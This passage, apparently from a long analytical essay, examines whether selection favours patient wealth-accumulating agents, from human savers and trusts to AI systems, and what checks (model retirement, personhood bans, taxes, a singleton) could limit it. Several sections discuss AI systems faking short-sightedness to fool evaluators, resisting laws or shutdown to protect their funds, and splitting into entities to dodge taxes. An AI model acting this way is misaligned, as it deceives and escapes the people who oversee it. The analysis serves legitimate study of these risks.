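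| Conditions | Agent with a habit of reinvesting | Agent that cares about round 100 | Agent that cares only about this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment grows by 5% a round | Invests | Invests | Spends |
| Investment shrinks by 20% a round, but beer keeps in storage | Invests, and has 11% left after ten rounds | Stores | Spends |
| Round 100, the announced end of the game | Invests | Spends | Spends |

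If patience itself gives an advantage, agents that care about round 100 should gain on both the agents that spend at once and the habitual investors when conditions change without warning. If they gain only on the agents that spend at once, a fixed rule works as well as caring about the future. Each horizon would have to be paired with several goals, some about humans and some about the agent's own farms, to separate the effect of a goal's content from the effect of its horizon. The first runs should keep constitutions fixed. Later runs could allow revision, with random allocation of farms as a control, to test whether the horizons survive.

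Instructions might change what agents write without changing what they prefer. One way to check is to alter a model's internal activity directly, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues did to shift Qwen3-4B's preferences. At the best setting, the odds that it would favour a long-term option over a short-term one rose by a factor of about 3.4. Experimenters could run otherwise identical farms with different strengths of this adjustment. They would have to keep it moderate because the model's writing got worse at high strengths, and a loss caused by incoherence would not be evidence about patience.

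## The human record of patient saving, and what automation would change

Patient people are only somewhat richer than others of their age, and money that people set aside to grow for generations has usually fallen short of their hopes. People have differed in patience and left wealth to their heirs for so long that, if patience were enough, the heirs of the most patient savers should own nearly everything by now.

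### Patience and wealth within a lifetime

The best evidence on patient saving within a single lifetime comes from Denmark, where official records show what each person owns. For *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020), Epper, Fehr and colleagues asked 3,620 Danes in their thirties and early forties to divide small sums of real money between two dates. In the main choices, a participant had ten blocks of money due in eight weeks and could delay any of them by another eight weeks for 5 to 25% interest. The researchers rated participants who delayed more blocks as more patient.

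From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher in wealth within their age group than the least patient third. Education predicted wealth about as well as patience did, and parental wealth predicted it about twice as well. If patience alone had determined the ranking, the gap would have been 67 percentiles, about ten times the actual gap. The actual gap was worth 215,000 kroner, or about $33,000, which was half the median person's wealth.

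An older survey asked 2,548 people aged 18 to 21 a crude question about time preference, and their answers predicted their wealth three decades later. This is evidence that patience and wealth aren't associated only because rich people find it easier to wait. When Epper and colleagues added 70 controls for other influences on wealth, such as income and education, three-quarters of the association remained, which suggests that saving accounts for much of it.

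The association between patience and wealth was close to zero among the poorest, who often can't borrow and so have little wealth whether they are patient or not. At the 95th percentile of wealth, it was about three times the average. This fits premise 4, but the hypothesis depends on the most patient few, and the test distinguishes poorly among them. Nineteen per cent of participants delayed every block in the main choices, so the researchers couldn't rank them against one another.

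### Patience across generations

For patience to compound beyond one lifetime, children have to acquire it from their parents. Galor and Özak (2016), in *The Agricultural Origins of Time Preference*, model how farming could have spread it. Each person has two working periods. Hunting, gathering and similar work yields $R_0$ in both. Planting crops yields only 1 in the first period but a larger amount, $R_1$, in the second. Nobody can borrow or store food, so people plant only if their discount factor exceeds

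$$\hat\beta=\frac{\ln R_0}{\ln R_1-\ln R_0}$$

If $R_0$ is 2 and $R_1$ is 5, planting appeals to anyone with a discount factor above 0.76. The number of children depends on income in the second period, so planters have 2.5 times as many children as non-planters, and their descendants would grow from 1% of the population to half in five generations. Real farmers can't have had so large an advantage, but a smaller one would still increase their descendants' share of the population.

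To test the idea, Galor and Özak estimated how many calories a hectare could produce around the world before industrialisation. They based the estimates on climate because farmers' patience might have affected what they grew. Countries where potential yields were one standard deviation higher now score about half a standard deviation higher on an index of long-term orientation. Places that gained better crops after 1500, when plants began to cross the Atlantic, also became more long-term oriented. Among children of immigrants, potential yields in the parents' home country predict long-term orientation, so families seem to pass some of it on.

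The patience that people pass on need not result from selection. In the model, people who plant also learn patience from being rewarded for waiting, and teach it to their children. The data can't separate this learning from selection. A patient population also doesn't imply that patient people own most of the wealth, because if everyone becomes equally patient, patience gives nobody a larger share.

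The economic historian Gregory Clark makes a bolder claim for selection. His *Genetically Capitalist?* finds that from at least 1250 the richest Englishmen who left wills had twice as many children as the poorest. Because the economy barely grew, many of those children had to move down the social scale. *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms* (Bowles, 2007) summarises Clark's view that they took their parents' diligence, patience and prudence with them, and that the gradual spread of these values eventually led to the industrial revolution. One of Clark's main pieces of evidence, quoted by Econlib (2007), is that interest rates fell from very high levels in the earliest societies to nearly modern ones by 1800.

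In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, Stefanski and Trew (2022) model how selection for patience could lower interest rates. They cite Clark's estimate that the real return on English land fell from around 10% in the thirteenth century to 1 or 2% today. In a simple economy without growth, a return of 10% implies a yearly discount factor of about 0.90, and a return of 4% implies 0.96. In their model, patient parents want more children, so patient dynasties slowly take over the population. When the model uses differences in patience taken from modern surveys, selection accounts for most of the fall in interest rates. In the published version, Stefanski and Trew (2024) call selection alone the key to the fall. But the main model assumes that children inherit their parents' discount factor exactly.

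*The Wealth Of One Nation*, a sceptical review from the Manhattan Institute, argues that legal protection for lenders is the more likely reason English interest rates were low. Better protection could lower rates a great deal. A lender who wants to earn 4% a year but sees a 6% risk of losing everything has to charge almost 11%, and would charge 4% if the risk disappeared. The review adds that even if the English were more patient, they could have learned patience rather than inherited it genetically.

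The link between patience and wealth also looks too weak to support Clark's argument. The Danish gap corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.1. Suppose the correlation was the same in medieval England, family size rose steadily with wealth so that the richest had twice as many children as the poorest, and children inherited 30% of their parents' departure from average patience. Average patience would then have risen by only about a tenth of a standard deviation between 1250 and 1800, or about a third with perfect inheritance. The true correlation is probably higher than 0.1, because a short experiment measures patience imperfectly, and thrift may have mattered more in 1300 than in modern Denmark. Even so, selection through wealth would need to have been several times stronger than in this estimate to change a whole society's patience much.

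### Money left to compound

Some savers have tried to keep their heirs from spending the money at all. In 1789, Benjamin Franklin added a codicil to his will that left Boston and Philadelphia £1,000 each to lend to young married craftsmen at 5% interest. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 in a hundred years. Each city would then spend £100,000 on public works and lend out the rest for another century, when the fund would reach more than £4 million, or about $18 million at the exchange rate of the day.

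Boston's fund held about $391,000 after its first century, two-thirds of what Franklin had predicted. That implies growth of 4.6% a year. Philadelphia's held only about $90,000, which implies 3%. Some borrowers failed to repay, and as apprenticeship declined, fewer craftsmen qualified for loans. When the funds ended around 1990, Boston's held about $5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million.

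Boston's managers did most of what a patient saver should do, but the fund grew only slightly faster than the American economy. It grew 88-fold in its first century, while nominal American output grew about 80-fold by the usual estimates. A saver who reinvests everything gains a larger share of influence only if the return exceeds the growth of everyone else's holdings, and safe loans at 5% barely met that condition in a fast-growing country.

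Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of a fortune of over £600,000 to accumulate until the last of his sons, grandsons and great-grandsons then living had died, which took until 1856. The will worried people. At 5% a year the money would have grown almost eighteenfold, and one estimate put the final sum at over £14 million. But lawsuits and other expenses used up most of the growth, and the heirs received little more than he had left.

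Before the outcome was known, Parliament passed the Accumulations Act of 1800, which stopped people from tying up income in this way for more than a limited period, such as 21 years after their death. English law's existing rule against perpetuities required a gift's owner to be settled within 21 years of the death of someone alive when the gift was made. Thellusson's will complied with that rule by naming only living descendants, so the courts upheld it. The new Act did not apply to his will.

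Charitable institutions can last much longer, but they exist to spend. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 6% and pays out 5% grows by about 1% a year, more slowly than the economy usually does. Harvard's endowment, the largest of any university, is worth more than $50 billion after nearly four centuries of gifts and investment, but that is only about 0.03% of what American households own. War and inflation can also destroy a fund quickly, as the German inflation of 1923 did to endowments that trustees had kept in bonds.

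Some of these obstacles have since weakened. England abolished the limit on accumulation for most new private trusts in 2010, but still limits how long they can last. South Dakota dropped its rule against perpetuities in 1983, and many other American states now allow trusts to last for centuries or forever. It will take a long time to find out whether trustees and descendants leave these trusts alone.

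### When capital no longer needs labour

There is also an economic reason why savers haven't pulled further ahead. In 2013, the economist Thomas Piketty argued that because the rich save more and earn higher returns, wealth tends to become ever more concentrated until wars or spendthrift heirs intervene. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, argues that Piketty was wrong about the past but would be right about a fully automated economy.

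As long as capital needs labour, accumulation limits itself, because extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them. When savers build up capital faster than the workforce grows, the return on capital falls and wages rise. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital doesn't easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, with 33 going to owners of capital and 67 to workers. Savers own half of the capital, and everyone else owns the rest. The savers then triple their holdings while the others keep theirs constant, so total capital doubles. In the first of two cases, capital and labour are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). In the second, machines can do any work that people can.

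| | At the start | After saving, if capital needs labour | After saving, if machines can replace workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 100 | 120 | 133 |
| Wages | 67 | 96 | 67 |
| Savers' income from capital | 17 | 18 | 50 |
| Others' income from capital | 17 | 6 | 17 |

If capital needs labour, the savers triple their capital but earn only 8% more from it. Their saving also reduces what other owners earn, and workers gain the most. If machines can replace workers, the savers' income from capital triples too. In this example wages stop rising but don't fall, and their share of total income shrinks with each further round of saving.

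High returns widen the gap further. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live entirely on investment income. One reinvests 90% of that income and the other 70%. At a return of 5%, the thriftier family is 2.6 times as rich as the other after a century. At 20%, it is 31 times as rich, although neither family has become more patient. A payout rule would also limit growth much less, since a foundation that earned 20% and paid out 5% would still grow by about 15% a year.

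Trammell and Patel conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to those who were wealthiest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs. Within this group, it would go to those who saved the most and invested to maximise long-run growth. The richest 1% of American households already own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the bottom half own 1%. Families that spent their capital could no longer rebuild it by working, so Trammell and Patel expect the rich to look for better ways to commit themselves and their heirs to saving.

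Even then, patience would not be enough, because an owner can also lose by taking too much or too little risk. The Kelly rule gives the amount of risk that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. Suppose an investor has a 60% chance of winning an even-money bet each year. Under the Kelly rule, the investor would stake a fifth of their wealth each time, and it would typically grow about 2% a year. An investor who spent nothing but staked half would typically lose about 3% a year, and would fall behind a less patient rival who took less risk.

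In a June 2026 conversation on Patel's podcast, Trammell said that some people in the past had wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but they left the money to children who squandered it or to foundations that spent it. Patel added that before index funds, it was hard to own a share of the whole economy. Since a few companies produce most of the growth, a family that missed them would fall behind however much it saved. Better investment advice from AI could remove this obstacle. If people also lived much longer, fewer fortunes would pass to heirs.

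### Objections to the forecast

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital could accumulate without limit. He points out that the progress that lets machines replace workers also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a return of 3%, a new machine has to earn 33% a year to be worth building. For capital to grow forever, new machines must keep earning that much however many already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops at some point, and capital might receive 70 or 80% of all income, but not 100%.

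This is a good objection to the prediction that workers' share of income will fall to zero, but it does little to show that impatient owners would keep their share. Albrecht's model assumes that all savers require the same return. If some require less than others, the most patient continue to save after the rest have stopped, as Ramsey conjectured. In the earlier example of 100 households, the one patient household ended up with about 34% of all income when a third of income went to capital. If three-quarters went to capital, it would end up with about 75%.

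Trammell and Patel clarified in January 2026 that they use "full automation" to mean that machines could make every good and service, or a close substitute, and that capital is abundant. It doesn't require people to stop working or wages to fall. On the podcast, Trammell accepted that workers might keep a large share of income if people eventually had enough of what machines make and spent more on services they want from a human. But he thought it more likely that new machine-made goods would keep appearing and that people would keep buying them.

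Another critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees in *Dos Capital* that the conclusion follows from the premises but finds several unstated premises implausible. These are that people will remain the main owners of capital, that they will invest sensibly in a world of minds more capable than their own, and that governments will respect property rights indefinitely, however large the fortunes become. History supports Mowshowitz on the last point, since Parliament restricted accumulation within three years of Thellusson's death, long before the fortune had become dangerous. Trammell and Patel say that they only want to explore what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated world, so the objection doesn't undermine their reasoning, though it is a reason to think the outcome less likely.

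### From patient owners to patient AI systems

The essay is about people who own machines, but on the podcast Patel extended the argument to AI systems. He argued that selection should favour agents and firms that grow, and that even a few that want to accumulate without limit could come to determine what the whole economy produces. The economist Alex Imas replied that people rarely want wealth for its own sake. They often want admiration, and many great industrialists ended up building libraries. Imas agreed that Patel would be right about an agent that valued accumulation in itself. An AI could have that goal, but it wouldn't need it to replace human workers.

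An AI that manages a patient person's money need not have patient goals. If a patient family and an impatient one use the same AI model to invest, selection can change which family is rich without changing any AI's goals. Similarly, the managers of Franklin's Boston fund kept it growing for a century without having to share Franklin's concern for the 1890s.

The human record of patient saving would apply to AI systems only if they controlled resources, decided for themselves how much to save, and kept their goals each time the model was replaced. Their savings would also have to be safe from developers, courts and legislatures. AI systems that met these conditions might save more successfully than human families, because they would not grow old and start giving their wealth away.

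An AI trustee would be an intermediate case. Suppose someone instructs an AI to let a fund grow for a thousand years and then dies, leaving nobody with the authority to change the instructions. The AI would save just as a patient AI would, even if it cared only about following its instructions today. The two would differ if a legislature considered a law to break up the fund. A trustee that only wanted to carry out its lawful instructions would hand over the money if the law passed, whereas one that cared about the outcome in a thousand years would have a reason to stop it from passing.

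## What could check the selection

Developers, legislatures and courts can interfere with the growth of patient systems. Developers already do so routinely by deciding which models to run, copy and build on, and they keep few models for long.

### Choosing which models to keep

According to Anthropic's retirement schedule, *Model deprecations*, Claude Opus 4.1 stayed in service for exactly a year and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 14 months. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, though the August 2024 version of GPT-4o will have lasted 29 months when it is retired in January 2027. In 14 months, a model whose savings grew 4 percentage points a year faster than its rivals' would get less than 5% ahead of them. A human owner with the same advantage for 30 years would end up 3.3 times as rich as their rivals.

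A patient model's advantage keeps compounding after the model is retired only if its successor has the same goals. *Heterogeneous time preference and the distribution of wealth* (Andolfatto and Redekop, 1998) studies an economy in which some owners die each period and leave their wealth to descendants whose patience is random. More patient owners are richer on average, but they never end up with all the wealth. The same would happen if each new model took over its predecessor's accounts and duties but not its goals. Even an occasional failure to pass on patience could be enough to stop the compounding. With yearly replacement, a 4% chance that a patient model's successor is short-sighted cancels a 4-point advantage in annual growth, if short-sighted models never have patient successors.

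A small, deliberate policy could also check the selection. If patient models gained 4% on the others with each replacement, developers could cancel the gain by discontinuing about 4% more of them. But an equally small preference for patient models would double the speed of selection. So when selection works through replacement, what developers and customers reward probably matters more than how much the systems save.

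Customers reward real usefulness when they see the results of a model's work before they next choose a model. For example, a customer whose website crashes overnight can switch suppliers in the morning. If the results arrive after the next choice, customers can judge only by how good the work looks. If the work takes more than a year or so to go wrong, the model responsible will often have been retired, although the developer may hold the failure against its successor. Selection for real short-term usefulness gives patience no advantage and works against any system that sets effort aside for later, but selection for appearances can favour a patient system because it has a reason to keep up appearances.

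GPT-4o's retirement shows that users can get a company to carry a trait they like into later models. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users wanted more time to switch and preferred its conversational style and warmth (OpenAI, 2026). When OpenAI announced its final removal from ChatGPT, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but by then feedback from those who preferred it had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can judge warmth within a single conversation, so we can infer little from this case about traits whose effects take a year to appear.

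Developers could instead test for long-term goals and make fewer copies of the systems that seem to have them. Lo and Zhao's model of penalties shows how accurate the tests would have to be. Suppose real compliance reduces a system's growth by a fraction $c$, pretending to comply reduces it by $c_D$, and evaluators misjudge a fraction $\epsilon$ of the systems that don't pretend. If escaping human control costs more than pretending, real compliance wins only when the penalty lies between

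$$\pi_L=\frac{c}{1-2\epsilon+c\,\epsilon}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \pi_U=\frac{c_D-c}{\epsilon\,(1-c)}$$

If complying sets a system back by 10% and pretending sets it back by 15%, no penalty works when evaluators are wrong more than about 27% of the time. When they are wrong less than about 5.6% of the time, no penalty is too heavy to work.

A patient system loses almost nothing by pretending to be short-sighted in a short test, and for goal horizons this may be the greater difficulty. If a system loses no more by pretending than it would by being short-sighted, $\pi_U$ is zero or negative, and no penalty favours systems that really are short-sighted, however accurately evaluators judge systems that don't pretend. Developers would need tests that make systems lose more by pretending, such as long trials or inspection of a model's internal activity.

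Retirement also need not be permanent. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists safety among the reasons for such steps, which include interviewing models about their retirement. The prospect of revival should matter most to patient systems. If a system has a daily discount factor of 0.9999, running again in ten years is worth 69% as much to it as running now. At a factor of 0.99, it is worth almost nothing. Preservation may therefore give patient systems less reason to resist being switched off, but it also keeps exact copies of them, including their goals, that someone could restart later.

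### Property and accounts

An AI system that could own property might preserve its savings when its developer replaced it, for instance by leaving them to a successor it chose. Denying AI systems property would prevent the form of selection most like the one among Christiano's patient investors. It would not affect how developers choose models or how goals spread between running copies.

AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four American states that have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine state legislatures had introduced or passed such laws by June 2026, and Oklahoma's House approved its bill by 94 votes to 2. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a further proposal in Kentucky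 from September, which would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

Whether a law restricting AI property would check the selection depends partly on its wording. A bill in the Missouri House of Representatives would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, including financial accounts, and from serving as officers, directors or managers of companies. A law that covered only ownership would leave a system free to manage a fortune that legally belonged to someone else. But a ban on control is harder to apply, since ordinary trading software also controls money in some sense.

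Some agents have already had money at their disposal. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on X, whose creator, Andy Ayrey, looked after the wallet. A more ordinary way for an AI to control money could be through a company. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) reports that a state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business with only one human. If that person signed whatever the AI proposed, the AI would control the business's saving without owning anything.

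In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for today's leading AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They discuss the danger of machine corporations and recommend, among other measures, control by natural persons and a registration system. Control by a natural person would keep a human in charge of decisions about saving, provided that the human actually made them.

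On the other side, AI Frontiers considers bans premature, and The Regulatory Review objects that they close the question permanently while research on AI minds continues. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) responds to the worry that rights would prevent people from shutting down dangerous systems. It argues that even if some future AI systems counted as persons under American law, the law would still allow a mandatory off-switch. The switch would suspend a system reversibly, storing its weights and state, and would be subject to safety reviews. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify.

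Suspending an AI system may be a good safety measure, but a suspended system that owns assets can keep getting richer. If its holdings stay invested at 5% a year, they grow by 63% over a ten-year suspension, and it spends nothing in the meantime. To check selection through saving, a suspension order would also have to freeze or tax the system's assets.

A ban that applied in most places would slow this kind of selection but not stop it. If patient AI systems started with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew 4 percentage points a year faster than other owners' wealth, they would hold half of the total after 115 years. If bans cut their starting share a hundredfold and the remaining systems operated freely in permissive jurisdictions, reaching half would take 230 years. Owners can also move money to the places with the most favorable laws, as they did when American states began to allow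 trusts to last for centuries.

### Taxes, debt and newcomers

A wealth tax can cancel a difference in patience directly. Take the two owners from the simplest economic model, with discount rates of 1% and 5%. At a return $r$, their wealth grows at $r-1\%$ and $r-5\%$ a year. A yearly tax of 4% on the patient owner's wealth makes the two rates equal, whatever the return:

| Return on capital | Patient owner's growth, untaxed | Patient owner's growth, taxed at 4% | Impatient owner's growth, untaxed | Tax as a share of the patient owner's investment income |
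|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | −2% | −2% | 133% |
| 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 20% | 19% | 15% | 15% | 20% |

The tax would be hard to sustain at today's returns, because it would take most or all of what the patient owner earns. It would be much easier to bear in a fast-growing automated economy. If both owners paid it, their growth rates would fall equally and the patient one would pull ahead as quickly as before. The government therefore has to tax patient owners more heavily, and since it can't observe discount rates, it has to rely on signs such as high wealth or income.

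Income taxes whose rates rise with income automatically check selection for patience. Sarte (1997) proved in *Progressive taxation and income inequality in dynamic competitive equilibrium* that under such a tax, households with different degrees of patience can all keep a share of income permanently. As a patient household gets richer, it pays a higher rate, until saving is no more attractive to it than to anyone else.

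Li and Sarte (2001), in *Growth Effects of Progressive Taxes*, use a schedule in which a household with income $y$ pays the average rate

$$\tau=\zeta\left(\frac{y}{Y}\right)^{\varphi}$$

where $Y$ is average income, $\zeta$ sets the level of the tax and $\varphi$ sets how steeply it rises. The rate on the last dollar earned is $(1+\varphi)\tau$. In the long run, all households' incomes grow at the same pace, which requires the patient households' after-tax return to be lower by the difference in discount rates. With a 4-point difference and a pre-tax return of 10%, the two groups' rates on the last dollar have to be 40 points apart.

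Suppose half of all households are patient, $\zeta$ is 0.2, as in Li and Sarte's calibration, and $\varphi$ is 1. The patient half then ends up with 75% of all income and faces a marginal tax rate of 60%, while the impatient half faces a rate of 20%. If $\varphi$ is 2, the patient half's share falls to 58%, but its marginal rate rises to 82%. With a flat tax, where $\varphi$ is 0, nothing stops the patient half's share from growing.

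Li and Sarte chose discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 to reproduce the inequality of American incomes, so their model requires a difference of about 4 points. In their simulations, more progressive taxes lower long-run economic growth because they discourage the households that save most. Sarte also found that inequality can increase with progressivity, and that tax changes may take time to affect it.

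AI owners could defeat a progressive tax by splitting their income among many entities. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out, in an abstract reproduced in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), that AI entities cost almost nothing to create. If the law required each entity to hold some capital against the harm it might cause, an owner could split its activity among many thinly funded ones. Splitting would also reduce taxes. In the example with $\varphi=1$, if each patient owner split its income equally among ten entities, and average income per owner still set the tax schedule, the rate on its last dollar would fall from 60% to 6%. It would then pay less than the impatient owners and gain on them even faster than under a flat tax. To prevent this, tax authorities would have to trace all the entities back to whoever controlled them, and a public register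 like the one Hoel and Aguirre recommend would help.

Public debt can spread ownership of capital without anyone having to identify which households are patient. In Bouché and Pakhnin's model, households live forever and have different discount factors. New households keep arriving with no wealth, and existing ones don't plan for them. If capital and labour are substitutes and utility has constant curvature, the economy has a single steady state per person. In it, either the most patient households own all the capital, as Ramsey conjectured, or less patient ones own some too. They prove that public debt, a tax on labour income or a subsidy to capital moves the economy from the first outcome to the second.

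All three measures can raise the return that savers receive, though the last two look like gifts to the rich. Debt absorbs savings that would otherwise have bought machines, and a labour tax leaves newcomers less to save. Both make capital scarcer, which raises its return, while a subsidy raises the saver's return directly. Once the return exceeds the discount rate of the second most patient group, that group starts to save as well.

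The newcomers are essential because in Ramsey's fixed population, the most patient household saves until the return falls to its own discount rate. When newcomers keep arriving, each established patient household can keep getting richer without patient households as a group outgrowing the economy, though its wealth can't grow faster than the population forever. With logarithmic utility and no technical progress, the return savers receive can therefore settle above the lowest discount rate by at most the yearly rate at which newcomers arrive. For an owner with a discount rate of 5% to hold capital alongside one with a rate of 1%, the population has to grow by more than 4% a year.

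Human populations rarely grow that fast, and even when differences in patience are small, it can take a lot of public debt before the less patient begin to save. In a rough version of the model, the population grows by 2% a year, half of the newcomers have a discount rate of 1%, and a third of income goes to capital, which loses 5% of its value a year. If the other half had a discount rate of 1.5%, they would begin to save once public debt reached about 2.3 times annual output. If their discount rate was 2%, debt would have to reach about 12 times annual output, far beyond what any government owes.

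A population of AI systems might easily grow fast enough to check selection for patience. If it doubled every year, new systems without wealth would keep diluting the holdings of the old ones, and even quite impatient owners could keep a share. This check fails if a patient system gives its copies part of its wealth, because the copies would then extend an existing fortune instead of starting without one.

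### A single authority or an early lock-in

Any place that adopts one of these checks gives something up, which invites others to do without it. Bostrom (2004) worries in *The Future of Human Evolution* that competition could eliminate agents who enjoy art, friendship and play for their own sake, along with consciousness itself. The only remedies he sees are to prevent the more competitive types from arising or to change conditions so that they are no longer more competitive. Prevention can't be enough, because some people would already copy themselves as often as possible if they could, and growth and learning can produce new competitive types even when copying is perfect.

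Bostrom suggests changing the conditions of selection through separate tax codes, subsidies, limits on ownership and bans on the most dangerous types. But a country that did this would fall behind countries that maximised production, so selection would resume among countries. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution permanently. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, or a shared moral code that included its own enforcement.

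The argument applies well to patience, since taxing the thriftiest owners reduces saving and, in Li and Sarte's model, growth. It is less convincing about how urgently a singleton is needed. A check that lowered a country's annual growth by 1 percentage point would take 69 years to halve its size relative to its rivals, and one that lowered growth by 5 points in a booming AI economy would take 14 years. Bostrom adds that countries might abandon such policies early if they expected to lose.

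In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes two possible checks besides a world government. Strong coordination among many powers could forbid practices that nobody wants but that competition rewards. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its rivals. Strong defences would protect a slow-growing community's existing holdings but not its share of the total, and its rivals could still claim everything that nobody owned yet. If each of the three conditions had a 20% chance of holding, assuming the others had failed, there would be a 51% chance that none would hold.

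Assadi also thinks that very rapid technological change weakens selection, because it may make an advantageous practice useless before the practice has had time to spread. This is another reason to expect weaker selection during an AI boom than after it.

A single authority could also stop selection permanently by fixing its own values. According to Assadi, AI could make this possible because systems that do most of the work and enforce the law do not have to age, can correct errors in their stored goals, and can return to an earlier version if their goals drift. Forethought warns that an early lock-in could prevent later generations from creating a very good future, even if most of them wanted one.

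Such technology would preserve short-sighted values as reliably as far-sighted ones. After ten years with a 4-point gap, patient systems that started with 1% of all resources would hold only 1.5%. If a lock-in at that point reflected everyone's holdings, the short-sighted would have nearly all the influence. But influence over a lock-in may not be proportional to wealth. An agent that cares only about this year has little reason to argue over rules for the next millennium, and might sell its vote for little. A patient minority could then write most of the permanent rules. The short-sighted could still cause a lock-in by accident, for instance by telling an AI to enforce today's laws and forgetting to include a way to change them.

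### How long a check has to hold

Most checks delay selection only while they last. If the 4% tax on the patient owner ended after 50 years, that owner's share would start to grow then, from the same level as before. An 8% tax would reduce the share from 1% to about 0.14% over the 50 years, and it would take another 50 years after the tax ended to return to 1%.

| How patient systems gain | Time from 1% to half | A check on it | Record so far |
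|---|---|---|---|
| Saving, with a 4-point gap | 115 years | Limits on how long income can accumulate | 210 years in England |
| Saving, with a 20-point gap | 23 years | Ban on AI personhood | Four years in Idaho |
| Copying, with a 2% gain each month | 19 years | Retiring models after a year or two | Two years at Anthropic |
| A goal that spreads between running copies | Possibly days | Suspending or changing the copies | About 16 hours in Grok's case |

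The English limit lasted long enough to cover the slow kind of selection. Courts, rather than a single far-sighted guardian, kept it going by applying it in case after case because it was the law. Wealth taxes have a mixed record. Norway has taxed wealth since 1892, but the OECD counted twelve member countries with such a tax in 1990 and four in 2017.

A short lapse does little damage in slow channels. Ten years without a tax, for example, would raise the patient share only from 1% to 1.5%. A goal that spread through shared memory, however, could reach most copies of a model before either company's normal notice period for retiring the model ended. OpenAI allows itself to retire models sooner for safety reasons, but someone would first have to notice the problem.

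One worry about all these measures is that they need someone far-sighted to maintain them. Suppose keeping a check in place brings people a benefit worth 100 in a century. Someone with a discount rate of 1% would pay up to 37 for it now, and someone with a rate of 5% would pay less than 1. Lo and Zhao identify a further difficulty when people have to do the work of rewarding AI systems for helping humans. If everyone shares the benefits equally, those who leave the work to others do better, and the practice dies out. Even if the work also brings some private benefit, the practice can survive only if enough people already take part.

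The worry is weaker for checks that benefit someone immediately. Anthropic retires old models, whatever their goals, to free capacity for new ones, and would have reason to continue even if it cared nothing about the next century. A wealth tax raises revenue this year, though the owners who pay it have more to spend on opposing it as they grow richer. Limits on what AIs can own suit human owners who don't want the competition, until one of them can earn more by holding property in their own name for an AI.

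A singleton meant to last for centuries is the hardest to maintain without foresight, because it has to spot and stop threats to its constitution long before they become dangerous. If a patient AI did this, selection for patience might end, but a patient system would already be in control.
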